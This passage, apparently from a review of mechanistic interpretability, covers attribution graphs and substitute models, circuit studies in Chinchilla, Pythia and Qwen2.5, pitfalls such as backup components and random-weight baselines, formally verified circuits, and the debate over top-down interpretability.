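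The best substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

To study one text, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also freeze the scaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine where each head copies information from. The corrected substitute gives the same scores as the original for that text. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanisms.

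With these parts frozen, the links between features are linear:

strength of link = activity of source feature × weight between the two features

The links into a feature add up to its total input. The nodes and links form an attribution graph, which leads from the words of the text to the score of the chosen token. Even a short text can produce millions of links, so a program removes the nodes and links that have little influence on the result. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features accounted for all the important inputs. Reducing it to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

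In the graph for Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, one route computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9, while others estimate the sum's size. Together they produce 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activity of the features for the final 6. The model then output 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model output 91. The routes are therefore real, but the graph doesn't describe them precisely enough to predict every result.

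More systematic checks gave similar results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and the corrected substitute, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers. In most case studies, they changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so these tests were coarse.

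A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, each prompt took a few hours of human effort, even when it was only tens of words long.

### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph built with frozen attention patterns doesn't show how the model computed those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because features marked B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. They say the graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

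Error nodes leave another gap in the trace, because they affect later nodes but have no inputs we can trace. In one example, a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may give a wrong answer because something switched off its "can't answer" features.

The substitute can also take shortcuts. For a question about Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen. The standard version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but tracing the route through the original model may require the longer one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which is to train the substitute to match both the original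 layer's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes.

The basic method had changed little by late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still describes frozen attention and error corrections, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists attention as something the explanation leaves out. Some substitutes match their originals closely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. We can't compare this directly with Anthropic's 50%, because the test texts differed and Anthropic left out easy cases.

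Results on images are more limited. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer classified images almost as well when features replaced only its late MLP layers, but performance fell when they replaced all the layers at every position. This is a serious gap for tracing a pixel change, because the early layers are closest to the pixels. For image generators, *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the graphs with the effects of removing features from the original model and found median correlations between 0.57 and 0.69. Computing a graph took an average of 23 minutes for one of the two newer sets and 46 minutes for the other.

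People still do much of the interpretation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. An online post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes a program that groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. Its groups had an average completeness of 0.83 on two circuits about capital cities, too few to show how well the program would work on other circuits.

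### Evidence on size

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tested whether circuit analysis tools would work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so they couldn't have studied the smaller model instead.

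The tools ran without difficulty on Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive direct contributions to the right answer. Patching these 45 components together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output.

The signals inside these heads were harder to interpret. They seemed to represent a letter's position in the list, such as "second item", and compressing them to three dimensions did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. When the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour.

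Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. For the John and Mary task, models with at least 160 million parameters used broadly the same three steps, although the smallest of these lacked one type of head that the others used. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. An explanation from a small model can therefore be a useful guide to a larger one, at least within one family and for tasks that the small model can do.

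*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia with the Qwen2.5 family of models. Each attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, the numbers that determine what a head can find and copy, while groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share them to save memory. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, each time choosing the head whose removal did the most damage, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took.

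| Model | John and Mary task | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M couldn't do the repeated-sequence task, so we can't infer anything about a circuit from that entry. In the other rows, the number of removals depends much more on the model family than on the number of parameters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 needed fewer removals on every task than a Pythia model one-fifth its size.

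This is good evidence that size alone doesn't determine how spread out a behaviour is. It is weaker evidence that sharing keys and values is the cause, because the families also differ in training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The counts also favour Qwen2.5 because removing one shared set of values affects six or seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first attention layer. Removing it may damage information that the model needs for many tasks, so although the head is easy to find, finding it doesn't explain how the model chooses "Mary".

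*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared how well people could predict what activates individual units in nine image models. Units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on larger datasets, and none of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Size alone therefore doesn't make a model easier to interpret, although a particular design can make some of a large model's circuits more compact.

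### What spoils a trace

Removing components one at a time can miss an important one that has a backup, just as switching off one pixel can miss a cause in min(1, x1 + x2). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discusses the hydra effect, a 2023 finding in which a behaviour continued through other routes after researchers removed components that seemed important. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that such backups explain some confusing results in Chinchilla. Removing every combination of components would reveal the backups but is rarely feasible.

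Components can also swap roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped doing so at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the overall method stayed the same. Further training can therefore make a list of heads outdated even though the description of the method is still correct.

Features only partly solve the problem of concepts that spread across many units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. The features became more specialised as the substitute grew. Circuits made from features can also leave out much of what the model does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews a study in which the circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means performing as well as the full model.

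A circuit may also depend on the examples used to find it. Venkatesh's result of 93 removals for Pythia-6.9B used 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew. With the 357 facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, only four removals were enough. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises other evidence that adding, removing or rewording a few examples can change a circuit considerably, making it unclear whether the circuit represents the behaviour or just the examples.

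Finally, some methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The paper by Méloux and colleagues takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical tests showed apparent brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model. They gave it random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier given the model's internal values could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive, because even random weights pass on some information about the words.

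Méloux and colleagues recommend applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights, and trusting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. For classifiers that read internal values, this check removed some false discoveries and made many other effects much smaller. The check can't show which of several explanations of a trained network is right. Interventions don't fully solve the problem either. They cite a proof that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed even on random networks.

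### Circuits with guarantees

Most tests check a circuit on a limited number of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that a circuit agrees with the full network for every small change to a given set of images. They feed the same image to both and use a verification program to check that the difference between their scores stays within a set limit. For MNIST, every pixel could change by up to 0.01, and the two scores for the correct digit had to stay within 2.0 of each other.

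Each circuit was built by removing components one at a time, keeping a removal only if the circuit still passed a test. One version of the test ran the circuit on three sample images, and the other required a proof covering all permitted changes to those images.

| Network's task | Components | Average circuit size, tested on samples | Average circuit size, with proof | Sample-tested circuits that hold for all permitted changes | Average time with proof |
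|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Guiding an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Most of the sample-tested circuits failed under small changes to the images used to find them, but adding a few components prevented this. A trace that is correct for one image may therefore be wrong for a slightly altered copy.

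Hadad and colleagues also show why removing components one at a time may not give the smallest circuit. Suppose a network combines the outputs of three components, x2, x1 and x1, with "exclusive or". The two copies of x1 cancel, so the result is x2. Removing any one component gives a wrong answer, so the method keeps all three, although removing both copies of x1 would leave a correct one-component circuit. They proved that, under certain conditions, the method does not miss such joint removals if the guarantee also covers all permitted values of the removed components. Even then, a smaller circuit may exist.

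The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and the larger traffic-sign network has fewer than 300,000. Chinchilla has more than 200,000 times as many parameters as the traffic-sign network.

Anani and colleagues reach larger networks by guaranteeing something else. Their guarantee covers changes to the set of examples, such as adding or replacing a few photographs of crocodiles, and not changes to the pixels. They delete random examples, run an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this many times. A component goes into the final circuit only if nearly all the runs select it. The number of edits that the guarantee covers is

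r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree. With both set to 0.9, the guarantee covers any four edits. It is statistical, because it relies on a limited number of random runs.

They tested this on ResNet and vision transformer image classifiers and on GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. On language tasks, the stable circuits used up to 80% fewer connections with the same or better accuracy. This suggests many of the discarded components reflected quirks of the examples. But a component can be stable without anyone knowing what it does, and the guarantee doesn't limit how the circuit's output responds to a changed pixel.

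### The argument for studying large models from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should stop giving mechanistic interpretability high priority. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. They think AI researchers should begin with large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule.

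Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that explaining a leading model to a person would mean compressing terabytes of weights into perhaps a paragraph. If that were possible, it would suggest that developers could have built a much simpler model. A short explanation will also tend to leave out rare cases, where many risks arise. They instead favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

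Researchers who trace mechanisms can reply that they don't need to compress the whole model. An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, and researchers can test it by changing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. The altered sum of 98 was a partial success for this kind of test. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues used to predict mistakes on long lists is more direct evidence on the point about rare cases, although it came from a specially trained sparse model.

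The studies of larger models support each side on different points. In Chinchilla, 45 components recovered almost all of the model's performance on multiple-choice questions, and small circuits worked in Pythia, so not every behaviour depends on countless weak connections. But recalling facts in Pythia could involve more than 100 heads, and the explanation of Chinchilla's heads became incomplete when the answer letters changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this last failure, which strongly supports their point about unusual cases. Their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too strong, given the interventions that worked. One of their examples, that heat maps barely change when weights become random, applies only to some heat-map methods.

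The two approaches also overlap. Tigges and colleagues found that a circuit's steps stayed the same while individual heads changed, which fits the advice to look for stable, higher-level patterns. But they had to trace the heads to find those steps. In a comment on Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, a reader named John described a similar result in a 3-billion-parameter language model. Removing features one at a time had almost no effect for 13 of the 15 features, but three groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature.

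Top-down methods need the same checks as circuits, because a pattern of activity that matches a concept can also appear in a random network. They are a sensible way to detect or change a general tendency without knowing every step. A pattern across the whole model isn't enough to explain how replacing "John" with "Mary" changed the answer, because it doesn't identify the components that carried the change.
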